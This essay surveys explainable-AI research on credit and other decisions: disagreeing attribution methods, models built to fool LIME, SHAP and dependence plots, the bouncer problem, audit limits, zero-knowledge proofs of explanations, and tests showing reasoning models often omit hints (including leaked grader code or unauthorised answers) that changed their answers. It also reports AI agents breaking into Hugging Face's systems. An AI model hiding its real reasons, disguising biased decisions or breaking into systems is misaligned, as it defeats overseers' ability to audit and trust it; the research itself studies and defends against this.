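The builder also chooses the model, which determines the exact shape of the decision boundary, the line between the cases a model accepts and those it refuses. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) to predict whether patients' diabetes would get worse. The models had similar accuracy, 71% and 74%, and agreed on 94% of their predictions. Yet even for patients on whom they agreed, SHAP could give quite different explanations for the two models. On the German Credit dataset, fewer than half of the counterfactuals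 that worked for a boosted tree also worked for a logistic regression, even when both models had made the same decision about the applicant.

Finally, SHAP and some counterfactual methods need reference data, and the builder usually supplies it. A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the bank drops its neural network and scores applicants with a formula, in thousands of pounds:

score = income − 2 × debts

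It lends to anyone who scores 20 or more. An applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 10 scores 10, so the bank refuses her. For a weighted sum like this, the standard SHAP value of an input is

weight × (her value − the average value in the reference group)

The bank could compare her with all its applicants, or only with those who earn about as much as she does.

| Reference group | Average income | Average debts | Contribution of income | Contribution of debts |
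|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40 | 10 | 1 × (30 − 40) = −10 | −2 × (10 − 10) = 0 |
| Applicants with similar incomes | 30 | 5 | 1 × (30 − 30) = 0 | −2 × (10 − 5) = −10 |

The average applicant in either group scores 20, so both rows account for the same 10-point shortfall. A letter based on the top row would give her income as the only reason for the shortfall, and a letter based on the bottom row would give only her debts. Both letters would be arithmetically correct. The top row explains why she scored lower than the typical applicant, and the bottom row explains why she scored lower than people on her income. Bordt and colleagues got much the same result with an artificial dataset of two population groups. When they changed the reference data from one group to everybody, almost all of the attribution moved from one input to the other.

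Counterfactuals don't identify one correct explanation here either, because she would have got the loan with an income of 40 or with debts of 5.

The formula in this example is simple and transparent, so complexity can't explain the disagreement. The disagreement comes from asking how much each input contributed without specifying a reference group for comparison. A regulator could require every bank to use all applicants as the reference group, which would stop banks from choosing whichever group suited them. This would standardize the explanations, but the other comparison would still be true, and a particular applicant might find it more useful.

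### How often methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how often explanation methods disagree. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods, and 21 had often seen them disagree about the same prediction. The data scientists cared whether the methods picked out the same top inputs, in the same order and with the same sign. Matching numbers mattered less to them, because LIME and SHAP measure influence on different scales. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

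Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, takes the k most important inputs according to each method and calculates

number of inputs on both lists ÷ k

They applied the measures to LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods, which track how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. The models worked on four datasets: COMPAS records, German Credit, news articles and photographs.

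On the COMPAS records, which had only seven inputs, the researchers compared each method's full ranking of the inputs using a rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if two methods put the inputs in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 inputs, and more still on the news articles, where every word is an input. On the articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same positions.

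Results for photographs were mixed. When Krishna and colleagues divided each picture into a few large regions, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. When they compared two of the gradient methods pixel by pixel, the correlation was 0.001. The amount of disagreement depends heavily on the data and how finely it is divided, so a figure from one setting is a poor guide to another.

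These results are from 2022 and have since received a good reply. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that most of the reported disagreements are between methods that compute different quantities, so we should expect them to disagree. On this view, a disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same baseline and vary the inputs in the same way. Something is wrong with a method that ranks the inputs differently each time it runs with the same settings, but LIME and SHAP may differ without either being at fault.

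The objection is right, and it is useful to an engineer, who can find out what each method computes and choose the one that suits the job. It helps a loan applicant much less, because her letter lists "principal reasons" without naming the quantity behind them, and she would probably not recognise it if it did. Bordt and colleagues anticipated the objection and answered that it was their point, since the methods measure different things and there is no principled way to say which of them a builder should use. We can't expect a better method to end the argument either. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites theoretical work from 2022 showing that no single attribution method can approximate every model's behaviour faithfully. According to *GRANITE* (2026), methods can disagree even about an input that enters the model as a simple weighted term, if that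 input is correlated with others.

Explanation methods can agree and all be wrong, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* warns, so agreement alone is not a good reason to trust an explanation. A developer can also produce agreement on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree about them, and the developer can adjust how much the methods disagree. The aim was to help developers, but an outsider who sees three methods agree can't tell whether the decision was simple to explain or the developer trained the model to produce that agreement.

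Krishna and colleagues also asked people, mostly practitioners, which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. They chose SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it, and a method called Gradient × Input in only 7%. Some preferred a method because of its theory or because it was newer, and others picked the explanation that matched their intuition. Of the fourteen who had met such conflicts at work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. Picking the explanation that looks most sensible is a poor way to find out whether a model has learned something silly, because it tends to filter out the evidence.

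### Explanations that ignore the model

A decision may have several correct explanations, but not every explanation is correct. An explanation of a model should at least depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network, meet this low standard.

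One test destroys what the network has learned. The researchers replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output end. After each step they made a new saliency map for the same picture, such as a photograph of a bird, and compared it with the original map. By the end the network retained nothing it had learned about birds, so a map that still looked the same could not have been showing what it had learned.

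In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network on them. The network memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels but did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Two methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed because their maps changed when the network's layers were randomised. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed however many layers were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any trained network. The results for two other methods were less clear. The bird was still visible in their maps after many layers had been randomised, but the maps no longer agreed about which pixels counted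 for the prediction and which against. These methods multiply the gradient by the image, so the bird's outline shows through whatever the network computes. A person judging the maps by eye could easily have taken them for real explanations.

Later work has made conclusions about particular methods less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task. Its tests used images containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, only one of which determined the label. On these images, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed. But researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of image classifier and reports that the maps changed greatly when the weights did, as they should.

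The problem also occurs with data other than images. Bordt and colleagues trained one model to diagnose breast cancer and another of the same type on random labels. The first was 96% accurate and the second 36%, but their SHAP charts were hard to tell apart. A doctor who saw only the chart might not know whether the model had learned anything.

Passing a sanity check is also weak evidence for a method, because it shows that the explanation responds to the model but not that it describes the model correctly. In a harder test from 2019, researchers removed the inputs that a method had ranked as most important, retrained the model without them, and measured how much its accuracy fell. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair*, many popular methods did no better on this test than a random ranking. The same paper cites a 2022 study of chest X-rays in which all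 seven saliency methods did significantly worse than radiologists. That result is harder to interpret, because a map that highlights the wrong part of a lung may accurately show that the network relies on that part.

These tests can rule out some explanations objectively, because whether an explanation depends on the model is a fact that anyone with the model can check. But as Bordt and colleagues point out, two methods may pass every such check and still disagree, and then no further test shows which is more correct.

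### Innocent explanations of biased models

Beyond choosing among ordinary methods and settings, a builder who wanted to mislead people could design the model around the explanation method.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can be built to mislead LIME and SHAP, which both explain a decision by changing a person's details and seeing how the output changes. The altered people are often unrealistic, for instance a 25-year-old with 30 years of work experience. A model that can recognise such cases can treat them differently from real people, so the explanation describes how it treats the altered cases instead of how it treats real people.

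Slack and colleagues deliberately built discriminatory models. The decision depended only on race in the models for COMPAS data on 6,172 defendants and for data on crime in 1,994 American communities, and only on gender in the model for the 1,000 applicants in German Credit. They then disguised each model so that it would not discriminate on altered cases. They report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important for any of the test cases, although LIME seems to have been easier to fool. Other researchers have since looked for defences. *SHLIME* (2025), for example, recreates the attack to find a way to prevent it.

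More recent work extends the attack to partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one input. To plot the effect of age on car insurance claims, a program sets every customer's age to 20 and averages the predictions, then sets every age to 21, and so on. This creates some impossible customers, such as 20-year-olds who have held a licence for 40 years. Xin, Hooker and Huang exploited this in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024). Using about 100,000 French insurance records, they modified a model so that its plot for age became nearly flat, as if age made no difference, while its predictions for real customers stayed largely the same. They did something similar for age and race with COMPAS data.

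This can also work when inputs are less closely linked than age and driving experience. Xin and colleagues ran a simulation with six weakly correlated inputs (correlation 0.3), five of which affected the outcome. They altered the model so that one of the five appeared not to matter and the sixth appeared to matter a lot. On average, the altered model kept 92% of the original predictions on test data.

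This matters in practice because the national association of American insurance regulators, in its guidelines, expects insurers that use tree-based models to submit such plots, showing how each input relates to the prediction. In an article for business readers, Huang and Hooker warn of "interpretability arbitrage", in which a company satisfies its regulator with a reassuring plot without changing its decisions. They recommend examining how the model's decisions affect real groups of customers.

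A builder may not even need to change the model, because it can choose which true counterfactual to report. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a lender who tells a refused applicant that more pay and experience would have got her the loan, but doesn't tell her that being a man would have too.

Once Bob has seen the explanations, he could defend his choice by picking a rule that ranks it first. In another example from the same paper, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The counterfactual that changes the fewest details changes her gender and raises her income to €28,000. The one closest to her overall keeps her gender but gives her a permanent job, an income of €26,000 and one more year of age. Both ways of ranking counterfactuals are standard in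 the research literature, so either would look respectable.

Hinns and colleagues also tried this on real data. They generated ten counterfactuals for each person in a sample from the Adult-Income data and looked for explanations that never mentioned sex, marital status or family relationship. They judged an explanation by how few details it changed. For 92 of the first 100 people, an explanation that avoided these sensitive details was as good as the best one available.

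These experiments show what a builder could do, but not how often builders do it. Slack and colleagues made their racist models themselves, Xin and colleagues assumed a regulator who could not inspect the code, and Bob is fictional. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) presented manipulation as a danger to investigate before explanation methods came into wide use, not as a practice they had uncovered. Most banks may be honest, and a bank that designed a model to deceive its regulator would take a serious legal risk. Choosing a convenient true explanation is much less risky, so it seems more likely. The experiments do show that a reassuring explanation is weak evidence that a model is fair, at least when the person giving it benefits from reassuring people.

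### Interpretable models and the choice between them

Rudin proposes using inherently interpretable models instead of black boxes for important decisions. There would then be no separate explanation program that could misdescribe the model or be fooled by a disguised one. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, agree with Rudin that a model built to explain a black box can't match it completely, and add that people may not know how close the match is.

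Interpretable models remove most of the problems above, but only if the bank reveals the model. In the worked example the formula is interpretable, yet the bank can still send a letter that blames either income or debts. If the letter includes the formula, the applicant can work out for herself that either a higher income or smaller debts would have helped. She is no better off than with the neural network if the bank keeps the formula secret and sends only a list of reasons. Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism would not apply to interpretable models, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested such models where the builder and the recipient have opposing interests.

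A more basic limit is that many different models can be equally accurate. Suppose a bank tests two rules on its past borrowers. One refuses anyone with debts of more than £8,000, and the other refuses anyone who has lived at their address for less than two years. Each is right 80% of the time. An applicant with debts of £10,000 who moved house last year would be refused under both. The bank would tell her that she owes too much if it used the first rule, or that she moved too recently if it used the second. Either explanation would be completely faithful to the model, but she would conclude from the first that she should reduce her debts and from the second that she should wait before applying again.

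*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) uses SHAP to explain real models that make the same predictions, so neither the explanation method nor the decisions can account for any differences. The explanations still differ on which inputs mattered, and the paper attributes this largely to the family of model that the builder chose. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) suggests that explanations will differ when no single input dominates, because different kinds of model then rely on different and rather arbitrary sets of inputs. Credit decisions may often be like this, since income, debts, savings and past repayments all carry some of the same information.

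Rudin argues that if many models are about equally accurate, there is a good chance that at least one is simple enough to understand, so the bank has little excuse for using a black box. That is a strong argument for looking for a simple model, but the search may turn up several, and the bank cannot use accuracy to choose between them. It might choose the fairest, or the one whose reasons applicants are least likely to challenge. The applicant could confirm that the bank had followed its rule about debts, but she could not tell from the rule that the bank had considered another.

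## Proofs about whether a recipient can check a builder's explanation

If the bank keeps its model secret, the applicant has only her own details, the decision and one letter, so she cannot even confirm that the bank followed the rule its letter cites. An experiment can show that one way of checking the letter fails, but someone may later find a better way. A few computer scientists have therefore tried to prove what a person in her position could or could not find out using any method.

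### The bouncer problem

In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare such a bank to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. He can't admit this, so he tells one man that the problem is his white shoes. The man can check that he is wearing white shoes and that he is still outside, but not that the shoes are the reason.

In the formal version, the model runs on the provider's server, and a user who sends in some details sees only the decision and an explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan divide the inputs into legitimate features, such as income, and forbidden features, meaning any the provider does not want to admit using. The user wants to know whether the model is legitimate, which means that changing the forbidden features never changes its decision.

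The rules are fairly generous to the user. The provider has to explain every decision, and the explanation must fit both the user's details and the decision. A dishonest provider can still hide what it is doing:

1. It runs the real model, forbidden features included, and gets a decision.
2. It makes up a substitute model that uses only legitimate features and gives this user the same decision.
3. It explains the substitute, and sends that explanation with the real decision.

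Suppose the bank's real rule refuses women with debts above £5,000 and men with debts above £15,000. The bank refuses a woman who owes £10,000. To explain the decision, it deletes the question about sex and keeps only the part of the rule that applied to her ("refuse anyone with debts above £5,000"), so its letter to her gives her debts as the reason. Le Merrer and Trédan give an algorithm that does this to any decision tree by removing each question about a forbidden feature and keeping the branch that the user's answer led to.

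The woman can't detect this from any single letter, because an honest bank whose real rule was "refuse anyone with debts above £5,000" would send her the same decision and the same letter. Every legitimate model has an opposite that reverses all its decisions, and exactly one of the two agrees with the bank about her, so half of all possible legitimate models would work as substitutes. The bank also doesn't have to build its real model to fool LIME, as Slack and colleagues did, because the explanation program never accesses that model.

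Two people can together show that a model is not legitimate, which one person alone cannot do. Suppose the woman meets a man who also owes £10,000, matches her in every other legitimate feature, and got the loan. A legitimate model would have treated them the same, because it uses only legitimate features and theirs are identical. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such people an incoherent pair, and prove that every model that is not legitimate has at least one. (If it had none, its decisions would depend only on legitimate features, so it would be legitimate.) Finding a pair therefore proves that the model is not legitimate, but failing to find one proves nothing unless the search has covered every possible applicant.

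This proof exposes the bank by comparing two decisions, much as campaigners might test a nightclub by sending people who differ only in skin colour. The proof does not use the letters.

### How many pairs it takes

To see how hard the search is in practice, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on a version of the German Credit data with 24 features. They treated four features as forbidden: employment, sex and marital status (a single feature), age, and being a foreigner. They then took 50 people who were not in the training data and replaced each person's forbidden features with those of each of the other 49, which made 2,450 altered profiles for each network. Changing all four features at once flipped 4.25% of decisions on average, though the rate varied a good deal between networks.

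From these rates they worked out how many pairs a user would have to test to be 99% confident of catching the model. Their answers range from 160 pairs, if the user changes all four features, to 2,555 for sex and marital status alone. These numbers are too high. If a share p of the tested pairs is incoherent, the chance that n tests all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, so 99% confidence requires

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

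| Features changed | Decisions flipped | Pairs needed, by the formula | Pairs needed, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 245 | 490 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,703 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 368 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 106 | 160 |

The published numbers correspond to 99.9% confidence, and the entries for employment and age are swapped. The correct numbers are about a third lower, which makes the search easier but hardly helps the applicant, who has applied only once. A newspaper or a regulator could quite easily check 106 pairs if the bank allowed it.

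The bank might prevent this, since a provider can limit how many queries it answers or block someone who sends many nearly identical profiles. An outsider may also not know which features to hold constant. Facebook, for example, used up to 893 features to place advertisements, according to research that Le Merrer and Trédan cite. However, nobody designed these 30 networks to discriminate; they just had access to the four features and made some use of them. Le Merrer and Trédan expect a model that discriminates more to produce incoherent pairs more often, which would make the bank using it easier to catch.

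All this assumes a provider that is willing to lie. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) instead assume that every explanation is truthful, and study how many queries an auditor needs to find out whether a secret model uses a particular input. For a model that is a weighted sum, one query is enough if the explanation is the closest possible counterfactual.

The formula from the earlier example (income minus twice debts, with a pass mark of 20) shows why. The applicant has an income of 30 and debts of 10, in thousands of pounds. The closest counterfactual, the most similar person who would get the loan, has an income of 32 and debts of 6. The changes in income and debts, +2 and −4, are in the same proportion as their weights in the formula, 1 and −2. An input with no weight would not have changed, but if the bank had secretly given some weight to age, the closest counterfactual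 would have had a different age too.

Other truthful explanations can be much less useful. An anchor, for example, is a rule that defines a region around the applicant where the decision is always or nearly always the same. In the worst case, an auditor learns no more from anchors than from the decisions alone.

### Checking many explanations at once

Applicants could also pool their letters. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor, or a group of users, who collects the decisions and explanations of many randomly chosen people and checks them for consistency.

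Here, a local explanation is a region plus a simple rule that is supposed to hold inside it. A bank might tell someone that it refuses applicants with incomes between £28,000 and £32,000 and debts between £9,000 and £11,000. The explanation's error is the share of people in the region whom the model treats differently from the rule. If 100 past applicants fall in the region and the bank lent to 10 of them, the error is 10%. An auditor sets the largest acceptable error, γ, and tries to estimate what share of people received explanations with errors above it.

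To measure the error, the auditor has to find other people in the same region. Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region that any explanation uses. If λ is one in a million, an auditor who has collected a million letters can expect to find about one person in that region, which is too few to estimate the error.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg turn this into a theorem. The auditor allows two margins of error, ε₁ on the threshold and ε₂ on the final estimate, and ε is the larger of them. Whatever method the auditor uses, there are a model and a set of explanations for which it gives a wrong answer at least a third of the time, if the number of letters is no more than

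c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

Here c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. When ε is small, this grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. They also describe a method that does work, and the number of letters it needs is, leaving out constants and logarithms,

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ × γ² × ε₁²)

This also grows in proportion to 1/λ, so the size of the regions largely determines whether an audit is feasible. The proof shows that combining a little evidence from each of many regions does not solve the problem in general, because for some models a few people from a region reveal nothing about whether its rule is right.

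The region in which an explanation is accurate can be very small when a model has many inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model outputs yes on the inner and outer spheres and no on the middle one. Each explanation consists of a ball around a person and a flat boundary through the ball. For a person on the outer sphere, either the explanation is wrong about at least a sixth of the people in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs.

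With 20 inputs, that is less than one person in a billion. For this value of λ, with ε at 1% and the constants from the proof, the lower bound implies that about 84,000 letters would not be enough. With 30 inputs, two billion would not be enough.

These are worst cases, and real data about loan applicants doesn't lie on concentric spheres. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that people can audit anchors on tables with few columns, but expect problems with images and other data with very many inputs. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) further supports their negative result for anchors. The theorem doesn't cover SHAP, because SHAP explanations don't specify a region. It also assumes that the auditor can't choose which applicants' letters to see. An auditor who could submit invented applicants could put them all in one region, though someone would have to know what realistic applicants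 in that region look like.

An applicant may learn less than she thinks from even an honest explanation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start with all the models that, as far as she knows, the bank might be using. The decision about her rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. The researchers call the explanation informative if ruling out those further models reduces the number of possible patterns of decisions about a random sample of other people.

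They prove that SHAP is uninformative in this sense if the model could be any decision tree, and that counterfactuals are uninformative if it could be any smooth function. The bank may be right that £45,000 would have been enough, yet a sufficiently irregular network could refuse the same applicant at £46,000. The same methods become informative if she knows that the tree has few levels, or that the model's output changes only gradually. The bank could therefore make its explanations more useful by including a guarantee about the model's simplicity, though she would need to be able to check that guarantee.

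### Proving the explanation without revealing the model

The bouncer's trick works because nothing ties the explanation to the model that made the decision. Yadav and colleagues designed their system, ExpProof, to tie the two together while keeping the model secret. It uses two standard cryptographic tools, a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof. To make the commitment, the bank publishes a string computed from its model's weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the bank cannot later produce different weights that match it. The zero-knowledge proof lets the bank convince somebody that it did a calculation correctly on secret data without revealing the data.

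The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Before taking applications, the bank commits to its weights and to a secret random number. It also commits to its settings for LIME, or publishes them.
2. The applicant sends in her details and a random number of her own. The two numbers together determine which invented applicants LIME will use, so neither side can pick them.
3. The bank runs the network on her and on the invented applicants, fits LIME's linear model, and sends her the decision, the explanation and a proof.
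4. Her software checks the proof against the published commitment.

Proofs of this kind are slow to produce, so Yadav and colleagues look for shortcuts. One shortcut works because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. The bank proves only that no other fit of the linear model could have been noticeably better, rather than proving every step of the fitting. To do this, it uses a companion calculation that gives a lower bound on the fitting error.

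In tests on three standard datasets, including German Credit, the bank's side took at most about 90 seconds to produce a proof for a neural network. The proof was at most about 13 kilobytes and took at most about 0.12 seconds to check, so an applicant could presumably check it on a phone.

If the proof passes verification, the bank used the committed model both to decide and to explain, and ran LIME as agreed. It could not have used another model for the explanation or rerun LIME until the random numbers produced a convenient answer. The applicant can confirm this from her own letter alone, which she could not do in the bouncer problem.

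The networks in these tests had only two layers of 16 units each. The main tests used 300 invented applicants for every explanation, and the bank has to prove the network's output for each one. *FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system called zkLLM can prove a single output of a language model with 13 billion parameters in 15 minutes. At that speed, proving 300 outputs one after another would take 75 hours. But the technique is developing quickly. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a version for DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, in which the proof size and checking time stay constant.

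The method has limitations besides speed. The bank still chooses the explanation method and its settings, though it has to do so in advance and can't tailor them to a particular applicant. A model built to fool LIME would also pass, because running LIME correctly on it produces an innocent-looking explanation. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that preventing it requires a proof of how the bank trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) offers such a proof for XGBoost, a popular program for training boosted trees.

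The bank would have to prove separately that its model is fair. Zhang and colleagues do this by calculating a limit on the gap between the two groups from the model's weights and general statistics about the population, such as average incomes from a census. Proving the model's decisions on a public dataset and comparing the groups would be slow, and the result may not hold for other people. They proved their result for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds, while earlier systems could handle only hundreds or thousands. The limit is an estimate of how unfair the model could be, so a fair model might still score badly.

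In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found that six of nine published schemes for cryptographically certifying models were at least partly vulnerable, because their guarantees may hold only for the data used in the audit.

The applicant's software can confirm that the bank computed LIME's coefficients correctly, but she may not understand what they mean. Few people could check the cryptography themselves, so in practice she would be trusting whoever wrote the software. That may well be more reasonable than trusting the bank, since experts can inspect the software in public.

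### Giving an auditor access

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg instead conclude from their theorem that the only way forward is a third-party auditor with much more access to the model, perhaps including its parameters and training data. Such an auditor could search for incoherent pairs with unlimited queries, try several explanation methods, and look for signs that someone had built the model to deceive one of them. Unlike a cryptographic proof, which settles one question chosen in advance, an auditor can follow up anything that looks odd.

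To test how much access this takes, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied what they could see. In one test, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's real response to a different input, chosen to be plausible. The auditor had to tell these swapped responses from honest ones. Its score was the chance that it would rate a random swapped response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

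With only the final decisions, the auditor scored about 0.5, however many queries it made. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05, bringing the total to about 0.7, which is still far from certainty. The audited models were 1,500 small artificial classifiers with five inputs each, so the exact figures may not carry over to a bank's models.

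The results were different when the auditor had to estimate the gap between a model's average decisions for two groups. Looking inside the model hardly helped, while more queries and a larger auditing network helped a good deal. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs. A regulator who suspects the bank of refusing too many women may therefore learn more from a large sample of decisions than from the model's weights.

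More access can give auditors false confidence. In a third test, on language models, auditors with full access scored 0.99 at spotting the kind of lie they had trained on but averaged 0.67 on new kinds.

Judging every case in a large sample is expensive if people have to do it, but the builder could do most of that work. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) analyses protocols in which the auditor does not have to trust the builder. Suppose a bank claims that its model is right about 90% of applicants, and the auditor wants to check this to within one percentage point. In the simplest protocol, the auditor draws a sample of around 10,000 people, the bank reports whether the model was right about each, and the auditor rechecks a few hundred at random. To shift the reported accuracy by a full point, the bank would have to misreport at least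 1% of the cases, and 300 random checks would catch at least one of these 95% of the time. The auditor still has to find the 10,000 people, and the paper proves that, in general, the builder's help cannot avoid this when the data have to come from the real world.

In practice, outside auditors rarely get full access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders examining the most advanced AI systems can often only send queries and read the answers, and that developers decide whether to allow even this. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes a similar gap in access between external researchers and companies' own teams.

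Outside investigators may have limited access even after a serious incident. After AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

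Companies have some reason to resist audits, since an auditor could leak trade secrets or personal data. A cryptographic proof avoids that risk. The bank can also send a proof with every letter, whereas an auditor typically examines a model once, and the bank might change the model the following week.

The two approaches would work better together. An auditor could examine the model in confidence and sign the bank's commitment to it. Each applicant's software could then confirm that her decision and explanation came from the audited model. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for fairness, in which the owner proves once that a model is fair and clients then check that each decision came from it. The applicant would rely on the auditor's judgement instead of the bank's word. That is not much of an improvement if the bank chooses and pays the auditor and decides what the auditor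 may see.

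## Tests of whether language models report their own reasoning accurately

The bank's neural network needed a second program to explain it, but a language model can write its own explanation. Suppose the bank replaces the network with a language model that reads the application, makes the decision and writes the letter explaining it. The model's explanation may still be wrong, although we usually expect people to know their own reasons better than a stranger does. Language models learn to write by predicting text, much of it by people, so a model can learn what a good reason for refusing a loan looks like, whether or not its own decisions depend on that reason.

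### Reasoning, summaries and explanations on request

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer because the model uses it as input when generating the answer.

The applicant would probably never see this reasoning. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show users what seems to be a summary. Even when the reasoning was accurate, a summary can mislead people by leaving out the step that mattered. The applicant could also ask the model afterwards why it had refused her, and it would write a new text in reply.

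In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that when a model is asked to explain an earlier output, its answer is not really an explanation. The model generates that answer as it would any other, by predicting one word after another. It has no record of the internal activity that led to the first output, so it cannot report on that activity. Sarkar gives the example of two New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. To check, they had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and ChatGPT said yes.

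This argument shows that a model's account of its reasoning isn't guaranteed to be accurate, but the account can still be right. The model might attribute its decision to the applicant's debts, and those debts might really have decided the matter. Some statements that models make about themselves also depend on what happens inside them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it replied that it could find no record of him. When they artificially activated the parts of the model that respond to familiar names, it named a sport, apparently at random. So its first reply depended partly on whether the name was familiar. Researchers therefore need to test how accurate a model's accounts are.

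### Testing with a hint

It is hard to check a model's stated reasons when nobody knows its real ones. Researchers get around this by planting a reason themselves:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, they treat the hint as a cause of the answer.
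4. They check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The score is

answers changed by the hint whose reasoning acknowledges it ÷ all answers changed by the hint

This is the same idea as the incoherent pair that exposed the dishonest bank. An auditor could submit one loan application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and check whether the model's reasoning ever mentions the applicant's sex.

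Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to their prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning did not mention them. Companies have since trained models specifically to reason at length, and *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) notes evidence that this may make the reasoning more faithful.

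Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models of this newer kind in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They used six hints:

- The user suggests an answer.
- The conversation contains an earlier turn in which the model appears to have chosen that answer.
- A black square marks the correct option in ten worked examples, and then marks the hinted option in the real question.
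- The question comes with metadata that includes an answer key.
- The prompt contains leaked code from the program that grades the answers.
- A message tells the model that it has gained unauthorised access to the system and gives it the answer.

Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer, so a lack of space doesn't seem to be the cause. Further training that rewarded the models for correct answers improved these rates a little before they levelled off.

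### Measurements in 2026

Newer results are better but vary widely. Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference.

Young scored every case in two ways. In one, Young asked another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, Young searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the cases without such phrases to a panel of three language models.

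| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

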